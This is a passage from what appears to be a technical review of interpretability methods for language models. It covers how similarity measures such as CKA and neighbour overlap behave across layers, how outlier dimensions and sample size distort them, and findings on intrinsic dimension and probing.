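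Gröger and colleagues applied the procedure to a claim by Huh and colleagues, the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, that models come to represent the world more alike as they become more capable, even if one model is trained on text and another on images. They compared 204 pairs of language and vision models on 1,024 images with captions, and took the best pair of layers each time. They then checked how closely the similarity followed the language model's capability:

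| Measure | Correlation with capability, raw | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Debiased CKA | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Procrustes (distance after the best rotation) | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Neighbour overlap, k = 10 | 0.85 | 0.84 |

The trend in neighbour overlap remained, but most of the trend in the other measures disappeared. The models became more alike in which inputs are neighbours, but not in how far apart the inputs are. Debiased CKA has no width baseline to remove, so its result suggests that in real models, chance variation and the choice of the best layers can matter more than my estimate for random vectors implies.

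These are comparisons between different models, so they don't tell us which similarities between the layers of one model would survive.

Calibration tests a similarity score against the possibility that the two layers are unrelated. Two layers of the same model are always related, because the model computes one from the other. Even the 204 pairs of language and vision models all passed the test at the 5% level. The size of the calibrated score is therefore more useful than whether it is above zero. An untrained copy of the model provides a stricter comparison, because its neighbouring layers also resemble each other.

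The procedure also assumes the rows are interchangeable. If a researcher keeps every token, shuffling tokens individually can set the threshold too low, because tokens from the same text are related. Gröger and colleagues recommend restricted shuffles for grouped data, which here could mean swapping whole texts of equal length.

Debiased CKA can err in the other direction. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features*, show that it comes out too low when the vectors contain only a sample of the neurons. On average, the true value shrinks by a factor of about

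1 / √((1 + (γ₁ − 1)/Q₁)(1 + (γ₂ − 1)/Q₂))

where γ is the participation ratio of each full set of neurons and Q is the number of neurons in the sample. With a participation ratio of 300 and samples of 200 neurons, two perfectly aligned sets score only 0.40, and adding more inputs doesn't help. Chun and colleagues offer a corrected estimator that recovered the true value in their simulations. Brain recordings always have this problem. Hidden states are complete, so it arises for language models only if someone keeps a random subset of the coordinates, for example to save memory.

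### A few coordinates can decide the score

Some language models have *outlier dimensions*, which are coordinates with far larger values than the rest. Li and Subramani found values of around 8,000 in the middle layers of Qwen2.5-1.5B, while the largest values in Llama-3-8B were 30 to 40.

Suppose that two hidden states of Qwen's width, 1,536, both have the value 8,000 in one coordinate, and that their other 1,535 coordinates are unrelated numbers with a magnitude of about 1. The cosine between them is 64,000,000/64,001,535, or 0.99998, and the other 1,535 coordinates barely affect it. With a shared value of 40 and Llama's width of 4,096, the cosine would be 0.28, still well above zero.

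CKA centres each coordinate, which removes an outlier that has the same value for every input. Centring doesn't help if the outlier is huge for some inputs and small for others, because its coordinate then has most of the variance. If one coordinate has 90% of the variance in each of two layers and the same values in both, their CKA is at least 0.81/0.82, or about 0.99, even if the layers have nothing else in common.

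This is a realistic case. Li and Subramani counted the principal components needed to cover 90% of the variance, using the hidden states of English words in sentences:

| Model | Width | First layer | Middle layer | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 768 | 402 | 1 | 3 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1,600 | 838 | 1 | 914 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 4,096 | 1,952 | 1 | 1,925 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1,536 | 835 | 1 | 452 |
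| Gemma-2-2B | 2,304 | 1,129 | 794 | 611 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 4,096 | 1,772 | 2,279 | 1,550 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4,096 | 1,722 | 2,051 | 1,119 |

In the middle layers of GPT-2, Pythia and Qwen2.5-1.5B, a single direction accounts for most of the variance in the hidden states. A block of these layers with a CKA near 1 might show only that they share this direction, and the block's edges might be where the direction appears and disappears. The same block in Llama would need another explanation. Probes could still read grammatical features from the middle layers of the first three models with high accuracy, so the remaining variance isn't noise.

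An outlier coordinate can distort other similarity measures too. SVCCA's variance cut-off may leave very few directions. Neighbour overlap based on straight-line distance will mostly pick neighbours with similar values in the outlier coordinate. Null calibration doesn't help, because the outlier values really are correlated between layers. Shuffling the texts removes that correlation, so the calibrated score stays high.

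One response is to drop the outlier coordinates. In *How Perturbations Propagate*, Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026) used CKA to compare GPT-2's hidden states for clean text with those for text containing typos and other errors. They removed from both matrices the five coordinates with the highest variance on the clean text. This is easy within one model, where a coordinate at one layer corresponds to the same coordinate at the next. But the researcher has to choose how many coordinates to remove, and the model may use them. The safest course is to report the score with and without the outliers, because if the two scores are close, the outliers weren't responsible for the result.

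### Is CKA any use for language models?

Cheng and colleagues relied mainly on information imbalance to compare the layers of their models, but they also tried neighbour overlap, RSA and linear CKA. They report that, of these three, only CKA gave interpretable results, which broadly matched those from information imbalance.

Acevedo, Laio and Baroni (2026), in *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs*, used a measure based on neighbours instead, because they said CKA had given "very weak signals" in high dimensions. They cite several earlier papers for this, including the one by Cheng and colleagues, which Laio and Baroni co-wrote. That citation is odd given what the paper reports.

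The two papers used similarity measures for different comparisons, which may explain some of the disagreement. Cheng and colleagues compared layers of the same model on the same texts, which are strongly related, and they had 10,000 texts for 4,096 dimensions. The baseline of ordinary CKA would be at most 0.29. Acevedo and colleagues compared different sentences at the same layer of DeepSeek-V3, such as a sentence and its paraphrase. They had only about 2,000 pairs, and in one version they joined the vectors of six tokens end to end, which gives tens of thousands of dimensions. Ordinary CKA could be close to 1 there even for unrelated sentences, so a real similarity could hardly raise it.

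This suggests that CKA is usable for comparing layers when there are many more texts than effective dimensions, preferably in its debiased form and after a check for outliers. Neighbour measures are easier to justify when the relationship is weak or there are few texts. Acevedo and colleagues also ran an appropriate control for their own measure, which is 1 minus the average of the information imbalance in both directions. It gave 0 at every layer for randomly paired sentences. Still, neighbour measures aren't a safe default, because Cheng and colleagues could not interpret neighbour overlap when comparing layers.

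### What a study of layer similarity should report

- The number of texts, the width of the model and the tokens used, along with the number of separate texts if every token is a row.
- The exact version of the measure: ordinary or debiased CKA, the number of neighbours, and whether the vectors were centred.
- The scores for shuffled texts at each pair of layers, with the selection step included if the study reports a best or worst pair.
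- The share of variance in the largest principal component at each layer, and the scores with and without any outlier dimensions.
- The same grid for an untrained copy of the model.
- The result from a second measure with different invariances, such as neighbour overlap next to debiased CKA.

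## The pattern of similarity across depth in decoder-only models

In decoder-only models, adjacent layers usually have the most similar hidden states, and similarity tends to fall as layers get further apart. The first few layers and the last one often differ from all the others. In some models, the layers in between form blocks in which every layer is similar to every other. Findings differ on how much the middle layers change, even between studies of the same model.

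### From GPT-2 and BERT to current models

In *Similarity Analysis of Contextual Word Representation Models*, Wu, Belinkov and colleagues (2020) compared GPT and GPT-2 with BERT, XLNet and ELMo. They ran the models on sentences from the Penn Treebank, a collection of annotated newspaper text, and scored every pair of layers for similarity using linear CKA, SVCCA, PWCCA and two measures based on individual coordinates.

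Adjacent layers were the most similar. Between the 12-layer and 24-layer versions of BERT, the best matches were at the same relative depth. XLNet's lower layers, however, resembled BERT's higher ones. Wu and colleagues guessed that this was because XLNet is trained to predict the words of a sentence in shuffled order. Across different kinds of model, the lower layers were more alike than the higher ones, perhaps because they are closer to the input, which is the same for every model.

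Many coordinates at one layer closely matched a coordinate at another layer of the same model, but few matched a coordinate in a different model. One would expect this if the residual additions keep a model's layers in the same coordinate system. Untrained models with random weights also had high CKA between their own layers, probably for the same reason.

In *A Sliding Layer Merging Method for Efficient Depth-Wise Pruning in LLMs*, Ding, Zhu and colleagues (2025) computed linear CKA between pairs of layers in three larger decoders, LLaMA2-7B, LLaMA3-8B and Vicuna-7B (a chat model based on Llama). In all three, the middle layers formed "patch-like" blocks of high similarity, while the first two layers and the last one were less similar to the rest.

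Usama and Jung (2026), in *Beyond Adjacent Layers*, counted the pairs of layers with a linear CKA of at least 0.8 in each of thirteen models. They used 512 passages of web text, each 128 tokens long, and averaged the hidden states of each passage. The percentages here are calculated from their counts and the number of layers in each model.

| Model | Layers | Adjacent pairs at 0.8 or above | Non-adjacent pairs at 0.8 or above | Share of non-adjacent pairs |
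|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 26 | 25 of 25 | 300 of 300 | 100% |
| SmolLM3-3B | 36 | 35 of 35 | 555 of 595 | 93% |
| StableLM-2-1.6B | 24 | 23 of 23 | 236 of 253 | 93% |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 28 | 27 of 27 | 327 of 351 | 93% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 32 | 31 of 31 | 376 of 465 | 81% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 36 | 34 of 35 | 336 of 595 | 56% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 28 | 25 of 27 | 138 of 351 | 39% |
| Mistral-7B | 32 | 30 of 31 | 182 of 465 | 39% |
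| Qwen2.5-7B | 28 | 26 of 27 | 125 of 351 | 36% |
| Qwen3-8B | 36 | 32 of 35 | 128 of 595 | 22% |
| Qwen3-14B | 40 | 37 of 39 | 158 of 741 | 21% |
| Qwen3-4B | 36 | 32 of 35 | 114 of 595 | 19% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 48 | 46 of 47 | 200 of 1,081 | 19% |

Usama and Jung emphasise that similar pairs of non-adjacent layers outnumber similar adjacent pairs by between 3.6 and 15.9 to one. A high ratio is to be expected, because a 36-layer model has 17 times as many non-adjacent pairs as adjacent ones. In Qwen3-4B, adjacent pairs were still much more likely to be similar, with 91% reaching a similarity of 0.8, compared with 19% of non-adjacent pairs.

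The similarity between distant layers varies a lot across models. In Gemma-2-2B, even the first and last layers had a similarity of at least 0.8, so any blocks in its grid must reflect differences between 0.8 and 1. In most of the Qwen models, the majority of distant pairs fell below 0.8.

Usama and Jung describe three phases in their grids: a few early layers, a large middle block and a late output phase. But in Qwen2.5-7B, layers 0 to 2 group with layers 19 to 27 rather than with the layers between them. Similarity in this model falls with the distance between layers and then recovers.

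This pattern could arise if Qwen2.5-7B has an outlier direction, like the one in the middle layer of the smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B, that appears after layer 2 and fades by layer 19.

### Does similarity have to fall with distance?

Jiang and colleagues prove a theorem about the decline with distance. Under its assumptions, any three layers in order satisfy

cos(h(l₁), h(l₃)) < cos(h(l₂), h(l₃)) for l₁ < l₂ < l₃

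so each hidden state becomes steadily more similar to a later one as the layers approach it.

The theorem depends on what they call the *geodesic curve assumption*. Suppose we treat the hidden states of all inputs at one layer as a cloud of points. The Wasserstein distance between two clouds measures the least movement that turns one into the other, and a geodesic is the shortest route between them. On this route, every point travels in a straight line at constant speed. Jiang and colleagues cite earlier work by Gai and Zhang, who argued that residual networks tend to learn such a route when training includes weight decay, a penalty on large weights. Each hidden state would then be a mixture of the first and last ones:

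h(x) = (1 − x) h(0) + x h(1)

where x runs from 0 at the first layer to 1 at the last.

The rest is geometry. Seen from the origin, a point that moves along a straight line turns steadily towards the line's end, so its angle with the end point can only shrink. If the first and last hidden states both have length 1 and their cosine is c, the cosine with the last layer rises at the rate

(1 − c²)(1 − x) / |h(x)|³

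which is positive until the end is reached, unless the two vectors lie on the same line. (The published derivation has an algebra slip at this step, but the conclusion is correct.) If the first and last hidden states are at right angles, for example, the cosine with the last layer is 0 at the start and 0.71 halfway.

Jiang and colleagues note that a real network may not follow the geodesic exactly, so similarity may not rise strictly for every input. Their grids fit the theorem on average. In the vision transformer DeiT-S, cosine similarity rose towards the diagonal along every row, and only a few images had negative cosines between distant layers. They found the same trend in the text half of CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, but they tested it on ten short captions that differed only in the object named.

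The assumption looks wrong for large language models, because Patrawala and colleagues found that adjacent updates partially cancel. A straight path at constant speed also can't produce blocks with sharp edges, because the direction of the vector changes smoothly. The recovery of similarity in Qwen2.5-7B also doesn't fit, although that result is for CKA and the theorem covers only cosine similarity.

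Many small additions would be expected to make similarity decline with distance whether or not they share a direction, so the decline doesn't confirm the assumption. In the earlier worked example, the cosine with the starting vector fell steadily even though the perpendicular updates made the path about as far from straight as possible.

### Separately trained models change in the same order

Wolfram and Schein compared the layers of different models, and their results are the best evidence that the change with depth is not mostly noise. If it were, each layer might disturb the arrangement of the texts arbitrarily, and distant layers would differ without the difference meaning anything.

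The study used 24 open-weight models from Google, Meta, Mistral, Microsoft and TII, a research institute in Abu Dhabi. The models had 1 to 70 billion parameters and 16 to 80 layers, and all except Falcon Mamba were transformers. The study computed the neighbour overlap between every layer of one model and every layer of another on 2,048 web texts, mostly news articles, using the ten nearest neighbours by cosine similarity.

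For the article about ice climbing, the results were:

| Layers compared | Shared neighbours |
|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B layer 10 and Llama-3.1-8B layer 30 | 0 of 10 |
| Llama-3.1-8B layer 10 and Gemma-2-9B layer 20 | 7 of 10 |
| Llama-3.1-8B layer 30 and Gemma-2-9B layer 40 | 6 of 10 |

If the layers between 10 and 30 had scrambled Llama's neighbours at random, Gemma's layers would have scrambled the neighbours differently, because Gemma started from different random weights and a different company trained it. Layer 30 of Llama and layer 40 of Gemma would then share about 0.05 neighbours on average, and they would share six or more in fewer than one in a trillion texts.

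The arrangement of neighbours changes with depth, and it changes in the same order in both models. The agreement between the models rules out noise. It also can't be explained by both models encoding the same obvious property, such as the topic, at every depth, because layers 10 and 30 of Llama would then share neighbours with each other, and they don't.

One text could be unusual by chance or hand-picked, so the full grids are better evidence. In every pair of models, the overlap was higher near the diagonal than away from it. This also shows that the neighbours change with depth within each model, because if all of Llama's layers had the same neighbours, they would all match a given layer of Gemma equally well.

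Neighbouring layers resemble each other, so the cells of a grid are not independent, and a statistical test of the diagonal has to account for this. Wolfram and Schein cut each grid into overlapping blocks of 5 by 5 cells and assembled randomly chosen blocks into 100,000 new grids. The new grids had the same local smoothness as the original but no overall diagonal. Wolfram and Schein compared the difference between near-diagonal and other cells in the original grid with the same difference in the new grids. The highest p-value for any pair of models was 0.005, or 0.015 with blocks of 10 by 10. The diagonal was also visible when they used a single nearest neighbour instead of ten.

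#### How the layers line up

The best matches were at roughly the same relative depth, but the depths can differ, as with layer 10 of Llama-3.1-8B (31% of the way through the model) and layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B (48%).

The stretching is more obvious between models of very different depth. When Wolfram and Schein compared Llama-3.1-70B, which has 80 layers, with the 32-layer Mistral-7B, the early layers matched almost one to one. Many middle layers of the larger model corresponded to a few in the smaller one, and the late layers were all fairly similar to one another. They suggest that any model needs a certain number of layers to parse its input, and that larger models use their extra layers for more abstract work. This is a reasonable guess, but the overlap scores don't test it.

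They also report that the best-matching layers are never far from the same relative depth. This is hard to reconcile with a one-to-one match between early layers, since layer 15 is 19% of the way through an 80-layer model and 47% of the way through a 32-layer one. Relative depth is probably a good guide to which layers match when models have similar numbers of layers, but a poor one for early layers when the numbers are very different.

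Unlike Wu and colleagues, Wolfram and Schein found that middle and late layers matched across models about as well as early ones. Wu and colleagues compared models trained on different tasks, which may have affected the higher layers more than the lower ones.

#### When the diagonal disappears

The pattern depends on the input. When Wolfram and Schein used 2,048 strings of 100 random characters, the models still shared many neighbours, but the diagonal disappeared. Early and late layers all resembled one another, across models and depths, while the middle layers of different models had little in common. The early and late layers mostly grouped strings by their last few characters, so a string ending in "Uc" had others with the same ending as neighbours. High similarity between an early layer and a late one can therefore come from a superficial feature that both encode.

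Further training can also make corresponding layers less similar. On web text, the similarity matrix for the base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-2-9B had a strong diagonal throughout. On prompts that test whether a model follows instructions, the two versions' later layers were much less similar. Only a weak diagonal remained when one model received English passages from books and the other received German translations of them.

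The shared order doesn't show that the models compute the same things. They learned the same task from web text that probably overlaps, and some of the 24 models are different versions of one model. Layer 10 of Llama and layer 20 of Gemma may share neighbours for the climbing article mostly because of the Twitter invitations. The evidence does show that the features that dominate the neighbours at a given depth are not an accident of one training run.

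### Why CKA makes Llama look more uniform

CKA gives a different picture of Llama. Goel, Agrawal and colleagues (2026), in *Surfing the Activation Wave*, wanted to know which layers of a large model should feed a smaller one that drafts text for it. They computed linear CKA between all layers of Qwen3-4B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and looked for boundaries using

δ(l) = ‖M(l+1, ·) − M(l, ·)‖

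where M(l, ·) is the row of the grid that contains layer l's scores with every layer. A large δ means that two adjacent layers relate very differently to the rest of the model. Qwen had several such boundaries, with two large compartments in the middle. Llama had similar CKA throughout, except for its first and last layers.

The results conflict on Llama, where Wolfram and Schein found that the neighbours change with depth, but Goel and colleagues found near-uniform similarity. Wolfram and Schein didn't include any Qwen models, so their results don't conflict with the compartments in Qwen3-4B. The explanations below for the Llama conflict are inferences from the methods, since neither paper tests them.

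Llama's uniformly high scores could be partly due to the small number of rows being compared. Goel and colleagues collected hidden states from 200 chat samples and kept the 30% of tokens at which the model was least certain what came next. They divided these into blocks of 32 tokens and averaged across blocks and samples, which left only 32 rows per layer. Each row is an average over many tokens that share only their position within a block. With 32 rows, ordinary CKA gives unrelated layers a score of about 0.99 when all 4,096 dimensions vary equally, and still gives them 0.76 when there are 100 effective dimensions.

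The small number of rows could even create a contrast between the models. Layers that vary along few effective dimensions have a lower baseline, so a model with such layers would have more low scores in its grid.

But the contrast between Llama and Qwen doesn't disappear with more data. Usama and Jung used 512 rows, 16 times as many, and found that 81% of the non-adjacent layer pairs in LLaMA-3.1-8B reached 0.8, compared with 19% in Qwen3-4B. They also used web text instead of chats, so the type of text doesn't fully explain the contrast.

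Their scores have a baseline too, though chance alone probably doesn't explain the result. Since 240 principal components cover half of the variance in Llama 3.1 8B's middle layer, its participation ratio is at most 960. With 512 rows, the baseline is at most 960/(960 + 512), or 0.65. This limit is rough because Li and Subramani used the hidden states of single words, while Usama and Jung used averages. Still, a baseline of 0.65 would raise a true CKA of 0.43 to 0.80, so some of the similar pairs in Llama may be much less similar than they look.

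The choice of measure seems a better explanation for the conflicting results on Llama. CKA mostly reflects the directions with the most variance, while neighbour overlap depends on small differences between texts that are close together. Suppose 2,000 texts fall into 20 well-separated topics of 100 texts each, and differences between topics make up 90% of the variance at two layers. The second layer keeps the topics where they were but rearranges the texts within each topic at random. If the remaining 10% of the variance is spread over at least as many other directions as the topic differences occupy, CKA stays at about 0.99. But each text's ten nearest neighbours are now a random ten of the other 99 texts on its topic, so neighbour overlap falls to 0.10.

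The choice of tokens could also matter. Wolfram and Schein used only the last token, while Goel and colleagues, and Usama and Jung, averaged over many tokens. Averaging could hide much of the change in individual hidden states while preserving what the tokens of a text have in common, such as its topic.

Computing debiased CKA and neighbour overlap on the same hidden states, for both last tokens and averages, would separate these explanations. Cheng and colleagues used both kinds of measure on the same layers but found only CKA interpretable, so comparing the measures with a single number of neighbours may not be enough.

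Outlier directions may also explain why Qwen has more compartments than Llama, since Llama-3.1-8B has no dominant one in its middle layer. However, Li and Subramani didn't examine Qwen3-4B, and one direction that appears and later fades would more naturally produce a single middle block than two.

### Similarity between sites inside the layers

All these grids have one entry per layer, so they don't show differences between the steps within a layer. In *Transferring an analysis of human brain organization to language models*, Lee, Yu and colleagues (2026) took vectors from 11 sites in each layer, or 352 sites in a 32-layer model. These include the normalised input to the attention step, the queries, keys and values that attention computes from it, and the intermediate results of the feed-forward step. They computed linear CKA between every pair of sites, using all the tokens in a set of maths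 problems as rows.

They then summarised the grid with a method that neuroscientists use to map the cerebral cortex. In brain research, the starting point is a table of how closely the activity of different regions is correlated. Here, CKA takes its place:

1. For each site, keep only the highest 10% of its CKA scores.
2. Compare sites by how similar these remaining scores are. Two sites count as close if they resemble the same other sites.
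3. Use diffusion-map embedding, which places close sites near each other along a few axes, and take the main axis.
4. Average the positions of the 11 sites in each layer, so that each layer has one position.

Lee and colleagues used this method to compare six base models with versions trained further on reasoning. The models were from the Ministral, Qwen and Llama families and had 3 to 14 billion parameters. In all six pairs, the positions of the layers followed much the same curve before and after the training. The shifts in position had local peaks, which the researchers used to select one span of neighbouring layers in each model. The spans covered 15% to 35% of the layers, and the average shift inside them was 1.3 to 2.7 times the average outside.

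The weight changes were spread across the layers, and their size didn't predict where the shifts were (median correlation −0.01). A layer's weights can evidently change a lot without much effect on how its vectors relate to those in other layers.

To test whether the spans mattered, Lee and colleagues copied the spans' weights from the reasoning-trained models into instruction-tuned versions of the same models, without further training. Average accuracy rose by 3.2 percentage points on the 87 maths problems they had used to find the spans, and by 4.2 and 5.1 points on two harder sets from the AIME competition. Copying the same number of layers from outside the span lowered accuracy on average. In all 18 combinations of model and test, the selected spans also did better than spans chosen by the size of the weight change or directly from changes in CKA.

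On 413 further problems not used to choose the spans, accuracy rose by 0.7 to 3.6 points in five of the six models and fell by one point in the sixth. Llama's accuracy on the AIME problems stayed near zero.

The location of a span also depends on the input and on the researchers' choices. When Lee and colleagues repeated the selection with AIME problems from 2024, the new span overlapped the original in only two of the six models, and with problems from 2025 it overlapped in none. They also used a stricter threshold for Llama because the usual one would have selected 15 of its 32 layers. It would therefore be premature to call these spans the place where a model reasons.

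In OLMo 3 7B, layers 8 to 14 gradually became less similar to the rest of the model during reasoning training. Most of their shift along the main axis happened in the first 12,000 training steps. Accuracy on the AIME problems then rose by another 13 to 18 points, while the position of these layers hardly changed.

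## What is lost and gained between the first layer and the last

Similarity scores measure how much the hidden states differ between two layers, but not what information changes. The training objective of a decoder-only model suggests an answer, because the vector at each position starts as the embedding of the current token and has to end as a prediction of the next one. In the family story, the vector at the last position starts as the embedding of "'s", and after the last layer it has to produce a high score for "daughter".

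Training should also put less pressure on the model to keep information about the current token in deeper layers. In the lower layers, a hidden state contributes to the prediction at its own position and, through attention, to predictions at later positions. No attention steps follow the last layer, so the final hidden state is useful only for predicting the next token, and training rewards keeping "'s" there only if it helps that prediction.

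### One architecture, three objectives

Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2019), in *The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer*, tested this idea by training the same small transformer, with six layers and hidden states of 512 numbers, in three ways. One version predicted the next word, one predicted masked words as BERT does, and one encoded English sentences for translation into German. All three started from the same weights, and their training data came from the same 5.8 million sentence pairs. The findings held for other random initial weights, for other amounts of data and for translation into French.

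Voita and colleagues estimated the mutual information between a hidden state and the token at its position, which is the number of bits by which knowing the hidden state reduces uncertainty about the token. For example, if a token is equally likely to be "is" or "was", there is one bit of uncertainty. If the hidden states fall into clusters, knowing the cluster removes the whole bit when each cluster contains only one of the two words, 0.53 bits when each is 90% one word and 10% the other, and nothing when each is an even mixture.

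They took five million occurrences of the 1,000 most frequent words and word pieces, sorted each layer's vectors into 10,000 clusters, and computed

I(T; C) = Σ p(t, c) log [p(t, c) / (p(t) p(c))]

where t is the token, c is the cluster, and the sum covers all combinations of the two.

| Training objective | Information about the input token, from the bottom layer to the top |
|---|---|
| Next word | falls steadily |
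| Masked word | falls, then recovers in the top two layers |
| Translation | falls, but much less sharply |

In the next-word model, information about the following word increased as information about the current one fell.

A second test suggests that the recovery in the masked-word model comes from predicting the word at each position rather than from returning to the input. Masked-word training also replaces some tokens with random ones. At those positions, information about the random token decreased across the layers while information about the original token increased. The top layers were therefore using the rest of the sentence to predict which word belonged there. In ordinary text, that is usually the word already present, so information about the input token recovers.

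Voita and colleagues point out that mutual information is hard to estimate from a finite sample, so they checked the result using nearest neighbours. For each of 100 words, they mixed 1,000 occurrences with 9,000 occurrences of words that are easy to confuse with it, such as "are", "was" and "were" for "is". They counted how many of each occurrence's nearest neighbours were the same word. The three curves looked much like those from the clusters.

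The same method showed that, in the next-word model, the identity of the previous word had less and less influence from layer to layer on which vectors were neighbours. To track grammar, the researchers labelled each word with a tag that specifies which kinds of phrase it combines with on its left and right. Information about the left half of the tag first increased and then decreased, as information about the right half built up. The model seems to work out the grammar of the preceding words and then replace it with predictions about what follows. Information about a token's position in the sentence also faded in the next-word and masked-word models, but the translation model still had some in its last layer.

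They also compared layers with PWCCA, using more than 100,000 tokens, which is plenty for vectors of 512 numbers. Models trained on different objectives differed far more than models trained on the same objective from different random starts, and the next-word model was the furthest from the other two. Each layer of the translation model changed the vectors less than the one before, but the next-word and masked-word models showed no such steady decline. PWCCA showed that the top layers of the masked-word model were still changing the vectors a lot, but only the tests of content could show that those layers were reconstructing words.

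The next-word model's attention mask hid the words to the right, so some of its differences from the other two models may come from the mask rather than the training objective. The comparison between the masked-word and translation models is cleaner because both see the whole sentence, and it still shows a difference, since only the masked-word model lost information about the token and then recovered it.

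#### What this predicts for BERT and GPT

If these results carry over to larger models, the identity of the current token should be hardest to read from BERT's middle layers and easier again near the top. Information about grammar and context should peak below the top, because the last layers encode specific words again. In a GPT-like model, the current token should become steadily harder to read from the first layer to the last, while the next token becomes easier to read. Information about the preceding text should peak in the middle layers and then fade where it doesn't help predict the next token.

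Voita and colleagues also used their results to explain why masked-word training was then giving better models for other language tasks. The last layers of a next-word model have discarded much of the information about the current and earlier tokens, and they can't represent later tokens well because the model has no access to them. But this is mainly an argument against using the last layer of such a model, and the middle layers may still work well for other tasks.

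#### Lost in what sense?

*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that two different prompts almost never give exactly the same hidden state at the last position of a decoder-only model. The set of weights that would make two prompts share a state has zero volume, so random initialisation misses it with probability 1, and ordinary gradient descent doesn't lead into it. The proof assumes smooth activation functions and exact arithmetic. The paper also tested six language models and found no two prompts with the same state in billions of comparisons.

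In principle, the last hidden state still determines the current token and everything before it. If the mutual information with the current token were computed from exact vectors instead of clusters, it would be the same at every layer. Voita and colleagues measured a decline because vectors for different words had moved close enough together to share clusters. The information became harder to read out, which is what "lost" means in the rest of this section.

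### The peak in intrinsic dimension

Voita and colleagues studied a six-layer model. Cheng and colleagues looked for a similar turning point in five much larger models: OPT-6.7B, Pythia-6.9B, OLMo-7B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B. They used sequences of only 20 tokens from novels, Wikipedia and the Pile (a mixed collection of text for training language models). They split 50,000 sequences from each source into five sets of 10,000. Sequences of 128 tokens gave very similar results in the two models they checked.

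They estimated the intrinsic dimension of the hidden states at each layer, which is roughly the number of independent directions in which a vector can move and still be near other vectors in the set. The estimate comes from distances between neighbours. In d dimensions, the number of points within a distance r grows as r^d, so reaching twice as many neighbours requires a distance 2^(1/d) times as large. Rearranged, this gives

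d ≈ log 2 / log(r₂ₖ / rₖ)

where rₖ is the distance to the k-th nearest neighbour. On a flat sheet, the 64th neighbour is about 1.41 times as far away as the 32nd, and the formula gives 2. If the 64th is only 1.05 times as far away, it gives 14. The estimator that Cheng and colleagues used, GRIDE, fits d to these ratios for all points at once. They chose k from a range in which the estimate was stable, typically around 32.

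In four of the models, the intrinsic dimension rose from about layer 6 or 7 to a peak and had mostly fallen again by layer 20. In OPT, the peak came later, from about layer 17 to layer 23. All five models had a second peak near the end, which was smaller than the first except in OLMo.

The main peak depends on both the text and the training. When the researchers shuffled the tokens of each corpus, which kept the word frequencies but destroyed grammar and meaning, the dimension stayed low at every layer. In Pythia's published checkpoints, the peak was absent before training and grew during it. Smaller and larger Pythia models, with 2.8 and 12 billion parameters, also had the peak.

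#### The first layer's neighbours disappear

Cheng and colleagues then used information imbalance to test how well each layer's nearest neighbours predicted those in the first layer. The prediction was at or near its worst around the peak, where texts that were close together had been far apart in the first layer.

In the first layer, a text's neighbours were probably texts with the same or a similar last token, because the comparison uses only the last position's vector, which has gathered little context by then. By the peak, something else determines which texts are close. Neighbours can change completely while the old information remains in directions that contribute little to the distances, so Cheng and colleagues go too far in concluding that the layers at the peak no longer contain the information from the initial representation.

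The peak layers also predicted relatively few of the layers that followed them, but the peak layers of different models predicted one another well. This fits Wolfram and Schein's later finding that the neighbours of hidden states change in the same order across the layers of separately trained models.

#### What the probes found at the peak

To find out what replaced the initial information, Cheng and colleagues trained a separate neural network with 200 hidden units on each layer's vectors for each of five tasks.

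| What the probe had to detect | Accuracy from the first layer to the last |
|---|---|
| The length of the sentence, in five bands | drops sharply from around the start of the peak |
| Which of 1,000 words the sentence contains | drops after the first few layers, often recovers somewhat after the peak |
| Whether two neighbouring words have swapped places | reaches or nears its maximum during the peak, then stays fairly flat |
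| Whether two joined clauses are in the wrong order | much the same |
| Whether a random word has replaced a noun or verb | much the same |

When the researchers shuffled the correct answers, the probes did no better than chance, so they weren't just memorising the examples. The performance of linear probes for film-review sentiment and toxic comments also levelled off during the peak.

OPT provides the most convincing evidence that these changes are linked. In OPT, the peak came about ten layers later than in the other models, and so did the drop in the sentence-length probe and the levelling-off of the grammar and meaning probes. If the changes happened at a fixed depth, they should have occurred at the same depth in OPT as in the other models.

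The peak still doesn't cleanly separate surface form from meaning. Cheng and colleagues left out five of the benchmark's ten tasks. Probes for three of these, which test tense and whether the subject and object are singular or plural, scored near the maximum across the layers, perhaps because of accidental clues in the data. Results on the other two, which test sentence structure, were hard to interpret. The remaining tasks are evidence that the information probes can easily read out changes, but they don't show that a model does no grammatical analysis before the peak.

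The recovery in the word-content task also complicates the account by Voita and colleagues. The task tests for words anywhere in the sentence rather than the current token, but Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026) found in *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* that information about the current token also partly recovers before a final decline. Cheng and colleagues suggest that word content returns because the model is preparing to output a specific word, which seems plausible since texts often repeat words and names. So the training objective doesn't require a steady loss of information about the input words, only that what remains at the end is useful for the prediction.

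Cheng and colleagues also report that models with an earlier peak predicted text better, with a rank correlation of 0.65 between the peak's starting point and the average prediction error (p = 0.01). They attribute this to early analysis of the input leaving more layers for refining the prediction. However, the 15 data points come from only five models on three corpora, so they aren't independent and the p-value overstates the evidence.

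### Does the dimension really rise?

*Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (Schulte and Rügamer, 2026) argues that the true intrinsic dimension can't rise from one layer to the next, although the estimates rise in almost every study. Each layer is a Lipschitz map, so the distance between two outputs is never more than a fixed multiple of the distance between the inputs. Such a map can fold or flatten a surface, but it can't turn a line into a sheet. In language models, the true dimension is zero at every layer, because a limited text length allows only finitely many inputs and a finite set of points has dimension zero.

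Schulte and Rügamer reproduced the rise and fall in Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Pythia-6.9B, and traced it to the distances between neighbours. In the early layers, near and far neighbours moved away by similar amounts, which pushed the ratio of their distances towards 1. If the 32nd and 64th neighbours are at distances of 10 and 11, the formula above gives a dimension of 7. If both move 10 further away, to 20 and 21, it gives 14.

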